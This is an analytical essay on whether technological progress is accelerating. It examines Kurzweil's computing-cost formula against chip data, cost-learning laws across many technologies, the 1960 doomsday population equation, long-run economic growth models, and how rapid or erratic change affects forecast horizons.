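Nagy and colleagues also fitted Kurzweil's double exponential and a curve made of two ordinary exponentials, the second steeper than the first. On a score that penalises extra parameters, the two-piece curve scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, and the hyperbola scored better than the double exponential in four. The differences were too small to pick a winner, so the data are equally consistent with a single increase in the rate of improvement and with continuous acceleration towards infinity. The dates at which the hyperbolas reach infinity were too uncertain to use.

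Nagy and colleagues distrusted the two-piece curve as a forecast because if there can be two trends, there can be a third. A third trend was in fact starting in 2006, when Koh and Magee published their data.

### Why clock speeds stopped rising

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it takes per second. For decades, engineers could raise it whenever they shrank the transistors, because smaller transistors also ran at lower voltages. A chip's power use therefore depended on its area, not on how many transistors it held, a relationship called Dennard scaling. Dennard scaling ended around 2004. Raising the clock speed then made chips hotter, because engineers could not lower the voltage further without letting too much current leak through transistors that were switched off.

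Intel's fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, and twenty years later its fastest desktop processor peaked at about 6.2. At the pace Nordhaus measured between the 1990s and the early 2000s, clock speeds would have reached nearly 1,000 gigahertz. Kurzweil's 2005 book used a 2002 industry roadmap to project continued exponential growth in clock speed to 2016. MIRI's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* notes that actual speeds fell far short of the roadmap.

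Moore's law continued to hold despite this, because it concerns the number of transistors on a chip. Chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. Extra cores help with work that a program can divide up, such as drawing separate parts of an image, but do much less for a calculation in which each step depends on the result of the previous one.

*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extends Nordhaus's approach to 2022, using tests based on real programs. It covers ordinary central processors (CPUs) and graphics processors (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once and now run most AI. The next table converts the paper's base-ten logarithms into yearly percentages.

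| Processors | Yearly growth in computing per dollar | Doubling time | Doubling time by Kurzweil's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs, 2000–2005 | 57% | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| CPUs, 2005–2015 | 23% | 3.4 years | 1.1 years |
| CPUs, 2015–2022 | 3% | 21 years | 1.0 year |
| GPUs, 2006–2015 | 39% | 2.1 years | 1.1 years |
| GPUs, 2015–2022 | 21% | 3.7 years | 1.0 year |

The 3% figure probably understates the rate of improvement. It averages four tests, and on one of them the cost of computing rose by about 15% a year, perhaps because demand from AI and the pandemic chip shortage pushed up prices. On the other three, the cost fell by an average of about 9% a year. Most of the data also come from expensive servers.

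GPUs improved faster than CPUs, so they could be called the new paradigm that Kurzweil's theory requires, but their improvement also slowed after 2015. When Coyle and Hampton weighted the two types of chip by their shares of the world's top 500 supercomputers, they found that computing per dollar grew by about 15% a year after 2015, slower than in any of Nordhaus's post-war decades.

Moore's law has also slowed. Nagy and colleagues quote the investor Steve Jurvetson as saying in 2004 that the cost of a chip factory was doubling every three years. In slides for a 2026 workshop at Stanford, the computer scientist John Hennessy expected chips, especially memory chips, to fall further behind Moore's law. He listed stacked chips as the way forward and named cooling and manufacturing defects among the obstacles.

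### Kurzweil's formula in 2023

For 2023, Kurzweil's formula gives 1.1 × 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000, which he rounded to 10^16 in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*.

In Bessemer Venture Partners' 2024 interview *AI escape velocity*, Kurzweil said that a Google chip performed 130 billion calculations per second per dollar. That is 1.3 × 10^14 calculations per second for $1,000, about one-eightieth of what the formula predicted. Letters from Prometheus' newsletter essay *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) also puts the shortfall at two orders of magnitude.

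The size of the shortfall depends on the chip and on the precision, which is the number of binary digits (bits) used for each number. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes a much smaller circuit than multiplying two 32-bit numbers. AI programs tolerate the rounding errors that come with fewer bits, so AI chips have special circuits for short numbers. The table uses the gaming card's launch price of $1,600 and a price of about $30,000 for the H100, a data-centre chip.

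| What $1,000 bought around 2023 | Calculations per second | Shortfall from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 4090 gaming card, 8-bit | 4.1 × 10^14 | 26 times |
| Google chip, Kurzweil's figure | 1.3 × 10^14 | about 80 times |
| Nvidia H100, 8-bit | 6.6 × 10^13 | about 160 times |
| RTX 4090, 32-bit | 5.2 × 10^13 | about 210 times |
| H100, 32-bit | 2.2 × 10^12 | about 4,800 times |

The results differ by a factor of almost 200 between chips on sale at the same time, and the formula's figure is too high in every row. If the formula uses dollars from about 2000, adjusting for inflation shrinks each shortfall by a factor of 1.8, which explains only a little of the gap. Purchase prices also exclude electricity and cooling, as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes, so a cheap gaming card may be worse value than its price suggests.

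The 8-bit rows are the fairest test, because Kurzweil had assumed a saving of at least a hundredfold from neural-network calculations. Special circuits made the gaming card eight times faster than its 32-bit speed. If they had made it a hundred times faster, the formula would have been wrong by only a factor of two.

In Kurzweil's defence, a modest delay looks like an enormous error when growth is exponential. His formula reaches the Google chip's figure in 2017, or late 2017 after adjusting for inflation, so his forecast, made 22 years ahead, was five or six years early.

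But the delay will grow unless computing improves faster. In the formula, computing per dollar doubles every eleven months by 2023. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, found that leading AI chips became about 30% more cost-effective each year, a doubling time of more than two and a half years. Its newer analysis weighted each chip by what buyers spent on it and found growth of 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, or a doubling every 1.7 years. This measure counts an operation on 16-bit numbers as twice an 8-bit one, so chipmakers can't improve their score just by switching to shorter numbers. The newer rate is more than double what Coyle and Hampton found for GPUs after 2015, but it covers only three years and a different set of chips, so it is weak evidence of a new acceleration. If growth continued at 49% a year, $1,000 would buy 10^16 of the Google chip's calculations per second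 in about 2034.

The same figures are hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's explanation, in which the growth rate of computing per dollar rises in proportion to spending. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If a dollar buys 49% more computing power each year, spending on these chips must be growing by nearly 70% a year. AI chips are only part of all computing, but such a spending boom should have pushed the growth rate of computing per dollar far above its old level, and it hasn't.

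The straight line on Kurzweil's 2024 chart starts in 1939, five years before Nordhaus's break, so it omits most of the slow period that made the old chart bend upwards. His figures in the Science Friday interview *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024) imply an average doubling time of about nineteen months from 1939 to 2023. Together, the two records suggest that computing sped up enormously in the 1940s and has since improved at a high but varying rate.

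### Sixty-two technologies, then 1,757

Koh and Magee also applied their method to energy, measuring, for instance, how much energy a battery can store per kilogram or per dollar. Energy technologies improved by roughly 3 to 13% a year, compared with 20 to 40% for information technologies.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy and other colleagues compared rules for predicting costs across 62 technologies, from industrial chemicals to transistors and solar cells. Two rules did best, and they differ in what drives the improvement. Under a generalised Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, named after an engineer who studied aeroplane costs in 1936, cost falls by a constant percentage each time total production doubles. As equations, with x for total production so far, these are

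cost = B·e^(−mt) and cost = B·x^(−w).

If production grows exponentially, as e^(gt), Wright's law becomes B·e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with m = wg. Production grew roughly exponentially for most of the technologies, so the two rules gave nearly the same answers. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), by François Lafond and colleagues, found that even the two rules' errors usually have the same sign and a similar size.

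Under Wright's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, so a technology can improve faster when demand for it takes off and more slowly once the market fills. For example, if each doubling cuts costs by 20%, costs fall by 3% a year when cumulative production grows by 10% a year, and by 8% when it grows by 30%. But falling costs may also cause production to grow, since people buy more of whatever is getting cheaper.

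In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), J. Doyne Farmer and Lafond found that the costs of 53 technologies tended to fall exponentially, at different rates. They treated each technology's progress as a constant trend with random shocks.

These datasets all favour technologies with good records, and people tend to keep records of successes. Patents offer a way around this bias. Christopher Benson and Magee measured improvement rates for 28 kinds of technology, from about 3% a year for electric motors to 65% for optical communication, then looked for features of the patents that predicted these rates. According to *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017), a study that builds on their work, citations and publication dates explained 76% of the variation.

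Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, extended this to nearly the whole US patent system. They sorted patents into 1,757 domains, each with its own function and body of knowledge. They measured each patent's centrality in the citation network, which is roughly how many chains of later inventions run through it. They converted each domain's average centrality into an improvement rate, using the domains with known rates as a guide.

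The estimates run from about 2% a year, for mechanical devices that remove hair and wrinkles, to more than 200% for some kinds of network software. More than 80% of the domains improve by less than 25% a year. The highest estimates are the least reliable, because they lie far above any rate used to calibrate the method. Each domain counts once, whatever its economic size, so the 80% isn't a share of the economy.

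The study by Singh and colleagues is the best available evidence on how widely rates differ, and it strongly supports the claim that fast technologies are exceptional. It can't show whether rates are rising, because it gives each domain a single constant rate. Singh and colleagues justified this by citing earlier studies, including Nordhaus's, although he had found clear breaks in the trend in 1945 and 1985. They also dismissed S-curves as accurate only over short periods, which counts against Modis as well as Kurzweil.

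Improvement in the best available performance can speed up even if each technology improves at a constant rate. For example, if one storage technology improves by 10% a year and another starts ten times worse but improves by 30%, the second overtakes the first after about fourteen years. The best available storage then improves by 30% a year instead of 10%. If all rates are constant, a technology can overtake the leader only by improving faster, so improvement in the best available performance can speed up but never slow down. This could explain the bend that Nagy and colleagues found in their series of records, without any feedback from better tools. It can't explain the slowdown in processors after 2005, which shows that individual rates don't stay constant.

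### Solar cells, batteries and coal

Kurzweil told Science Friday that solar cells had become 99.7% cheaper since 1975, a fall of about 11% a year, which halves the price roughly every six years. The fall was uneven, as a shortage of purified silicon held prices up in the mid-2000s before they dropped quickly as Chinese factories expanded. By the bank Lazard's estimates, electricity from a new large solar plant became 89% cheaper between 2009 and 2019, or about 20% a year. Part of this faster fall was catching up after the shortage, so looking only at that decade would overstate any acceleration.

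Lithium-ion batteries have improved quickly or slowly depending on the measure. Their price fell by about 97% between 1991 and 2018, or 13% a year, while the energy they could hold per litre rose only about 3.4-fold, or less than 5% a year. The lower price greatly benefits car buyers, but aircraft designers need lighter and smaller batteries.

Coal has hardly improved. Adjusted for inflation, its price has fluctuated for more than a century with no clear long-term trend. Lazard's estimate for electricity from a new coal plant fell only 2% between 2009 and 2019, and the estimate for nuclear power rose.

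A steady fall in cost can transform an industry suddenly, without speeding up, once it makes the new technology cheaper than the old one. Solar power was more than three times as expensive as coal power in 2009 and less than half the price of coal power ten years later.

Replacing the old technology takes longer. Kurzweil expected solar and wind to supply all the world's energy within about ten years because their output was doubling every four years. At that rate, output would grow less than sixfold in ten years. Solar and wind supplied about 15% of the world's electricity in 2024, so they would reach close to 85% of today's electricity use, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people consume.

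### Why some technologies improve faster

Modular design is one explanation for why some technologies improve faster than others. In *Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2011), James McNerney, Farmer and colleagues modelled a machine whose parts affect one another. An engineer changes a part at random, which also alters the cost of the parts connected to it, and keeps the change only if the total cost falls. If every change affects d parts, cost is proportional to the number of attempts raised to the power −1/d. Halving the cost takes twice as many attempts when d is 1, but eight times as many when d is 3. In a jet engine, a hotter combustion chamber requires different turbine blades and cooling, whereas a factory can change the glass on a solar panel without redesigning the cell.

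*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), by Subarna Basnet and Magee, combines such interactions with differences in how performance changes with size. Chips improve greatly as their components shrink. Kurzweil estimated in 2001 that technology was shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension per decade. At that rate, a flat chip would hold 31 times as many components after ten years, a gain of about 41% a year, or a doubling about every two years. Many other machines don't improve by getting smaller, and power stations and cargo ships became cheaper to run per unit of output by getting bigger. Growth in size reaches practical limits much sooner, because large machines are hard to build, transport and repair.

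Physical limits also matter more for some technologies than for others. A coal plant can't turn all its heat into electricity, and even a perfect plant would still have to buy coal. Ordinary silicon solar cells can convert at most about a third of the energy in sunlight into electricity, and the best are already fairly close to that limit. But sunlight is free, so manufacturers could keep cutting the cost of electricity by making the same cell with less silicon and cheaper equipment.

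These explanations are hard to separate because the technologies that improve fastest tend to have several of these advantages. Chips and solar cells are small, fairly modular products that factories make in huge numbers for markets that have grown quickly. Nuclear reactors have none of these advantages. Nobody can say with confidence how much each advantage contributes, because good cost records exist for only a few dozen technologies.

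## Population and world output over the long run

Records of individual technologies rarely go back more than two centuries, but estimates of world population go back thousands of years. For most of that time, they are also a rough measure of technology, because better farming mostly fed more people instead of making each person richer. Population is also the best-known example of superexponential growth, and of such growth ending.

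### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted a hyperbola to them:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. The formula typically came within about 7% of the population estimates, and it goes to infinity at t = 2026.87. The three engineers, who worked at the University of Illinois, gave the date in their paper's full title as Friday, 13 November 2026.

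The year 1960 is 66.87 years before 2026.87. Raising 66.87 to the power 0.99 gives 64.1, and dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives a figure of 2.8 billion for 1960.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8% too low |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6% too low |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 12% too high |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 3.4 times too high |
| January 2026 | 205 | 8.3 | 25 times too high |

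The exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The paper's stated error was 5.5 years either way, so the fit allowed any date from 2021 to 2032. The joke was easy to miss, and in 1960 TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* presented von Foerster as the latest person to foretell extinction and credited him with "earnest and scholarly equations".

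Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and colleagues proposed that because people can communicate, a larger human population can form larger coalitions against nature, so its growth rate rises with its size. On their curve, each doubling takes about half the time left until the date when population becomes infinite. The doubling that began in 1960 should have taken 34 years, and one beginning in 2016 between five and six.

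The forecast held up well for three decades. Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday, the population was still slightly above the formula's prediction. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the forecast began to lose accuracy around 1993.

But total population can stay close to the curve for years after its growth rate has diverged. The formula implies a growth rate of 0.99/(2026.87 − t), which is 1.6% a year in the mid-1960s, 1.9% in the mid-1970s and 2.4% in the mid-1980s. Actual growth was about 2.0%, 1.9% and 1.8%. The growth rate had therefore stopped following the curve by about 1975. The total stayed close for another twenty years only because better medicine and sanitation had cut death rates after the Second World War, which put the population above the curve.

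The curve failed because people had fewer children. Von Foerster and colleagues had calculated that holding the population steady would require cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. They thought this would take a deliberate control mechanism, which they called a "peoplo-stat", and one of their suggestions was heavy taxes on large families. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the birth rate is now roughly half its 1960 level. In most countries it fell without any such tax. The population is still growing, partly because people live longer.

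World population growth has slowed in stages. *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) dates the highest percentage growth to 1963, at over 2% a year. The number of people added each year peaked later, at about 94 million in 1990, according to StatisticsTimes' *World population*. The total is still rising, and grew by 0.8% in the year to October 2025, according to DataReportal's *Digital 2026*. The United Nations (2024) expects it to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% in the projections of a decade earlier.

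The complex-systems researcher Luis Rocha discussed the 1960 paper with von Foerster. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) recalls that von Foerster wanted to push people into doing something about population growth, so it would be unfair to treat the paper as a failed prophecy. Rocha says that a 2026 retrospective in *Science* by Javier Birchenall covers the model's originality, early successes and eventual failure, but misses the humour.

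### More people, more ideas

The engineers had no economic theory of why larger populations grow faster, but Kremer (1993) supplied one in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. His theory starts from the fact that an idea takes the same resources to invent however many people use it. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them.

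Michael Kremer combined this with an assumption from Thomas Malthus, that population rises until income per person is back at a fixed low level. Let A be technology, p population and α the share of output that goes to labour, with the rest going to land. Then, with the amount of land fixed,

output = A·p^α

growth rate of A = g·p

growth rate of p = g·p/(1 − α).

The second line is the claim about inventors, where g is each person's research productivity. The third follows because output per person, A·p^(α − 1), must stay constant. If α is two thirds, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. The growth rate of population is then proportional to population, so the curve is a hyperbola.

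In Kremer's data, which run from one million BC to 1990, each additional billion people is associated with population growth about half a percentage point higher per year. If that relationship still held, today's population would be growing by more than 4% a year.

He also looked for evidence that didn't depend on one curve. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from the Old World. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500, the larger the region, the more advanced its technology was, with the Old World first and Tasmania last. But the test has only a handful of cases, and the regions differed in other ways that mattered, such as which wild plants and animals people could domesticate.

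Kremer's analysis suggests that the historical acceleration of technology required a growing population as well as better technology. He considered a model in which better technology raises its own growth rate and population has no effect. To match the history of population, the exponent φ in the growth equation would have to be about 4, so each doubling of technology would multiply its growth rate by eight. Technology roughly doubled between the Second World War and the time he wrote, without any such increase in its growth rate.

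The same theory explains why the acceleration ended. Population growth is limited by how many children people have. Once technology improves faster than population can grow, income per person rises. This at first allows more children to survive, but at high incomes parents tend to have fewer children, perhaps because their time is worth more and education costs more. Population growth then falls, and new ideas no longer lead to faster population growth. Kremer based the effect of high incomes on births on observation rather than deriving it from first principles, but his model does imply that incomes must eventually rise far enough for population growth to fall.

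Invention can continue even when better technology no longer leads to population growth. In the simplest version of Kremer's model, a constant population of eight billion keeps improving technology at a high, steady percentage rate. If ideas get harder to find, that rate instead declines towards zero as the population stops growing. In *Andrew Scott on Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, Straus reports research finding that lower birth rates have not reduced GDP so far. This is weak evidence that invention will hold up, though, because the number of researchers has kept growing much faster than the population.

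### Three eras or one curve

For the past century or two, world output has been a better measure of technology than population, because incomes have risen so much. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson described the history of world output as three eras, each with its own constant growth rate, rather than as one smooth acceleration.

| Era | Doubling time of world output | Became the larger part of the economy |
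|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

In Hanson's model, the economy is heading towards the 6.3-year doubling time in the last row. He estimated that the actual doubling time when he wrote was about 15 years. In his fit, the change from farming to industry is very gradual, because industrial methods improved farming as well as replacing it.

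Hanson's curve missed the data by an average of 1.7%, against 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which went to infinity in 2004. That comparison favors Hanson's curve, which has eight adjustable numbers, while a simple hyperbola has two or three. A better test is whether the model can predict data it wasn't fitted to. A related version with four exponentials, fitted only to data up to 1900, predicted that world output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and in Hanson's data it grew 37-fold. The three-era version, which he preferred, predicted only 22-fold growth.

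The three-era model has since erred in the other direction, overestimating growth. By my calculation, it implies that output grew by a factor of about 2.7 between 2000 and 2019, when output actually doubled. The comparison is a little unfair because Hanson's series includes an allowance for the value of new kinds of goods, which standard statistics mostly leave out.

Hanson's more famous conclusion is that output would double every one to two and a half weeks in a fourth era, if it brings a jump in growth similar to the previous two. Output doubled about 250 times as fast in the farming era as in the hunting era, and about 140 times as fast again in the industrial era. But the projection extrapolates from two jumps, and the timing of the next one is even less certain. One method of estimating it gave 1976 or 1996, which had already passed, and another gave 2067, 2075 or 2120.

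David Roodman tried to fix the single-curve model in a 2020 analysis for the funder Open Philanthropy. He modelled world output since 10,000 BC, letting the growth rate rise with output and adding random shocks, such as plagues and wars, that could raise or lower output. He hoped the shocks would make infinite output possible rather than inevitable, but output became infinite in nearly every simulation starting from 2019. The median date was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

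Roodman then tested his model by repeatedly fitting it to the data up to one date and simulating output at the next. Actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 exceeded 90% of the simulations, so the industrial revolution was a sharper break than his model predicts. All four readings since 1990 were low relative to the simulations. The gap has widened since he wrote. His fitted curve implied that output would rise by more than half between 2019 and 2025, but it rose by a little under a fifth.

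An endless series of Hanson's exponential eras would reach infinity at a finite date, as Roodman's model does, because the eras' total duration would be finite. If each era lasted about nine doublings and the next was always 140 times as fast, the era after industry would take about five months, the one after that about a day, and all the rest together less than an hour. Hanson didn't expect an endless series, because he thought the economy would soon reach physical limits. The models differ in how they treat steady growth. The steady growth since 1990 counts against Roodman's model, but in Hanson's, long periods of steady growth are normal between jumps and give no information about whether another jump is coming.

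### How good the ancient figures are

Ancient China and Rome took censuses, but for earlier periods, such as 5000 BC, scholars estimate population from archaeology and from guesses about how many people a given way of life could support. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones compiled the most widely used figures in 1978. In a passage that Roodman quotes, they defended their figures but conceded that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

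The later studies share those figures. Kremer took his population estimates for 10,000 BC to 1900 from McEvedy and Jones. DeLong (1998) used Kremer's population figures to estimate world output, and Hanson used DeLong's output figures. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that Angus Maddison's income estimates, the usual alternative, also rely on McEvedy and Jones for every date before 1500. Agreement between these studies is therefore weak evidence that the numbers are right.

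Estimates of ancient output are hardly independent of population estimates. Roodman's figure for 10,000 BC is four million people multiplied by $400 each, a standard guess at subsistence income. DeLong inferred early incomes from how fast the population was growing. Fitting a curve to world output before about 1800 therefore mostly means fitting it to population a second time.

The fit of the doomsday equation also depends on the population estimates used. For the year 1, the equation gives 95 million people, while Kremer's table lists 170 million. In 1960, the engineers could get an error of 7% only because their sources gave lower figures.

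Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* makes the most thorough case against the hyperbola. It examines the claim that from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century, growth rates tended to rise in proportion to the size of the economy. Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, accepts that growth jumped with the industrial revolution, but he argues that the earlier data are too poor to show a steady rise before it. He also argues that Kremer's regression mainly confirms the familiar fact that population grows faster now than it used to.

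Kremer's own table conflicts with the prediction that the population growth rate rises in proportion to population. Population grew from 14 million in 3000 BC to 170 million in the year 1, or 0.083% a year, and then at the same rate to 720 million in 1750. There were typically about seven times as many people in the second period, so the growth rate should have been about seven times as high. Instead it was the same in both periods, and close to the constant rate Hanson gives for the farming era.

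Kremer replies that random errors in the estimates would hide a link between population and growth, not create one. He adds that McEvedy and Jones pictured population as jumping after great inventions and then levelling off, so any bias would have worked against his theory. He also suggests that plague and the collapse of empires may have held growth down after the year 1. These points make the evidence less damaging, but the acceleration is still missing from the estimates. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky accepts that modern growth could result from either continuous acceleration or a fundamentally new mode.

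I find the step-like account more convincing for the period before 1750. After that, the population growth rate rose for two centuries, from about 0.4% a year to 2%, and those figures are good enough to trust.

### What a broken trend allows

The doomsday equation is useful evidence for sceptics of acceleration. It closely fit two thousand years of data and had a sensible mechanism, but the population growth rate peaked three years after publication, and nothing in the curve indicated that it would. Anyone who extends a superexponential trend in computing or AI therefore needs a reason, beyond a good fit to past data, to think that whatever drives the trend will continue.

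We can't infer that every accelerating trend is the start of an S-curve. On the usual S-curve, the percentage growth rate falls from the start, but population's growth rate was still rising after two centuries. A forecaster in 1900 who expected such a curve would have predicted population much less accurately than von Foerster's formula for most of the following century.

Accelerationists can answer that this trend ended for a known reason, which might not last. As people got richer, they stopped having more children, but a richer economy could build more machines. If AI can do the work that additional people used to do, higher output would again lead to more workers and inventors, and the feedback loop would resume without a rise in the birth rate.

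Roodman gives a simple example of how strong a complete feedback loop could be. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, reinvestment doubles all four inputs. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. In the next generation, each input gains four units instead of one, tripling from two to six, so output rises ninefold, to 36. The example makes the generous assumption that a unit of output always adds a unit of technology, however advanced technology already is.

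Tom Davidson's report for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, finds that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth once machines can replace labour very effectively. FAI's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that such results depend on a precise threshold. Growth eventually settles down if doubling the machines slightly less than doubles output, but keeps accelerating if it slightly more than doubles output.

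If every input could be doubled, as when robots build more robots, the economy should be close to the threshold for accelerating growth, and better technology would then push it over. But land, energy and any job that still needs a person don't double along with the machines, and each of these limits makes crossing the threshold less likely.

Whether an explosion is possible also depends heavily on who counts as an inventor. Kremer counted everyone, in a population growing by 1% a year, and illustrated his model with numbers that put β, the measure of how quickly ideas get harder to find, at 0.6. With β that low, machines that multiplied as technology improved would cause an explosion. The earlier estimate of about 3 for the American economy, which is too high for an explosion, counts only researchers.

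## Whether faster change shortens the reach of forecasts

Von Foerster's population formula worked for about three decades and then failed. Vernor Vinge expected forecasts of technology to fail much sooner as superhuman intelligence approached. In his 1993 essay, he suggested that science-fiction writers were the first to notice this. They had once set galactic empires millions of years ahead, but more and more of them now "felt an opaque wall across the future". The wall was so close that even stories about interplanetary travel seemed to lie beyond it.

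Stewart Brand, a writer who campaigns for long-term thinking, thought the prospect of a singularity made people look less far ahead, whether or not one ever came. In *The Clock of the Long Now* (1999), he wrote that people already measured the near future in months instead of years, and the distant future in years instead of decades or centuries. In his account, they treated anything a few decades away as unknowable and came to see haste as a virtue.

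He offered no survey to support this. His claim is also about how far ahead people choose to look, which is different from the prediction horizon, the furthest ahead a forecast can reach before its error exceeds a stated limit. People could stop planning for 2050 even if forecasts were as accurate as ever.

### Speed, shocks and superior minds

Erratic change shortens the prediction horizon, but fast change doesn't by itself. If a train travels at a steady 300 kilometres per hour, we can predict where it will be in an hour as easily as if it travelled at 30. If the driver brakes at random, we can't, even if the train is slow.

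Vinge's wall has a different cause. The future would depend on minds whose decisions people can't predict. Yudkowsky illustrates the strong form of this argument with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know where Deep Blue would move, you would have to play at its level. By the same reasoning, nobody could predict anything about a world run by minds smarter than ours.

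Most of us could have predicted that Deep Blue would beat us at chess, though not which moves it would make, because we knew its goal was to win. Similarly, someone who knew a superhuman machine's goals might predict the outcome without knowing how the machine would achieve it. Without knowing its goals, we couldn't predict even the outcome. Vinge thought people could still make their best guesses about what would follow the singularity by considering what a mind qualitatively better than ours would be like.

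Yudkowsky also pointed out that the claim that the future is unknowable conflicts with using smooth curves to date future inventions. Extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099 contradicts Vinge's school. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion school, which expects progress to depart from the old curve once faster minds do the research.

One can avoid the contradiction by trusting the curves only up to the arrival of superhuman intelligence. Vinge did roughly this when he used steady progress in hardware to predict that it would arrive between 2005 and 2030. But then the prediction horizon shrinks by one year every year because the arrival date gets closer, however fast or slowly technology changes in the meantime. If superhuman intelligence arrives in 2030, people could see 37 years ahead in 1993 and ten years ahead in 2020.

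### Measuring the horizon

Farmer and Lafond made the effect of erratic change measurable. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant trend plus a random shock, whose typical size is K. The shocks accumulate, so one bad year raises the expected cost in every later year. A forecaster estimates the trend from the last m years of data and extends it τ years ahead. The variance of the forecast's logarithmic error is then about

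K²(τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from the accumulated shocks and the second from misjudging the trend, which matters more the further ahead one extends it. Suppose K is 0.2, so that a typical shock moves the cost by about 20%, and the forecaster has 20 years of data. For a forecast ten years ahead, the typical error is 0.2 × √15, or 0.77, which is a factor of about 2.2. If we can tolerate an error of a factor of two, the prediction horizon is about 8.5 years.

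Doubling K cuts this to about 2.7 years. Doubling the trend changes nothing, because the trend doesn't appear in the formula.

These horizons are somewhat too long. When Farmer and Lafond forecast the costs of their 53 technologies as if from various past dates, the errors were larger than this formula predicts, apparently because a shock in one year tends to carry over into the next. Their correction for this shortens the 8.5-year horizon to about 5.5 years.

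In the data, technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, although the model allowed the trend and the shocks to vary independently. K was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the improvement rate, and this line explained 87% of the variation. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this relationship in advance. They suggested that investors might face a trade-off between risk and return, or that faster improvement might amplify fluctuations.

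This seems to support Vinge, but whether it does depends on what one is forecasting. The table applies the simple formula, with 20 years of data, to four of their technologies. The last column divides the typical error by the trend to show how many years early or late a technology would reach a given cost.

| Technology | Yearly fall in cost | K | Cost forecast typically wrong by a factor of two after | Typical error in the date, ten years ahead |
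|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk (US) | 2% | 0.02 | more than a century | 3.9 years |
| Solar modules | 10% | 0.15 | 13 years | 5.8 years |
| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | 6.3 years | 1.9 years |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 0.83 | 8 months | 3.8 years |

Forecasters can hardly predict the price of DNA sequencing in a given year, but they can predict when it will reach a given price about as well as they can for milk. Transistors improved far faster than solar modules, yet the dates when they would reach a given price were about three times as predictable. So these examples give no sign that rapid progress shortens the reach of forecasts when we measure that reach by dates.

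### When the trend shifts

The formula assumes a constant trend, but under the acceleration thesis the trend itself speeds up. Suppose there are no random shocks, but a technology's yearly improvement rate rises by one percentage point every year. A forecaster who extends the average rate of the past 20 years will be wrong by a factor of two after about five and a half years. Using only the last five years of data extends the horizon to about nine and a half years, because older data understate the current rate. A forecaster who knows how fast the rate is rising makes no error. Acceleration therefore shortens the horizon only for forecasters who don't expect it or misjudge it.

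If such acceleration were common, Farmer and Lafond should have found that older data made their forecasts worse. Instead, their errors kept falling as they used more history, up to 16 years, roughly as expected if each trend were constant. When they forecast more than about eleven years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted, although few technologies had long enough records to test this. Many of the records are for industrial chemicals and end around 1972, so the results are better evidence about ordinary manufacturing than about recent computing.

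Trends sometimes break, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) considers how this might happen to METR's measure of AI progress, the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time. That length doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The computing power used for AI also grew exponentially, and arguably drove the trend. If that growth slows as OpenAI's projection implies, AI that can do month-long tasks with 80% reliability arrives seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests. A longer or less noisy record of past performance would not have revealed this delay, because it depends on how much computing power companies can buy. Kurzweil's formula for computing, whose predictions ran five or six years early over a 22-year span, likewise assumed that a rising growth rate would keep rising.

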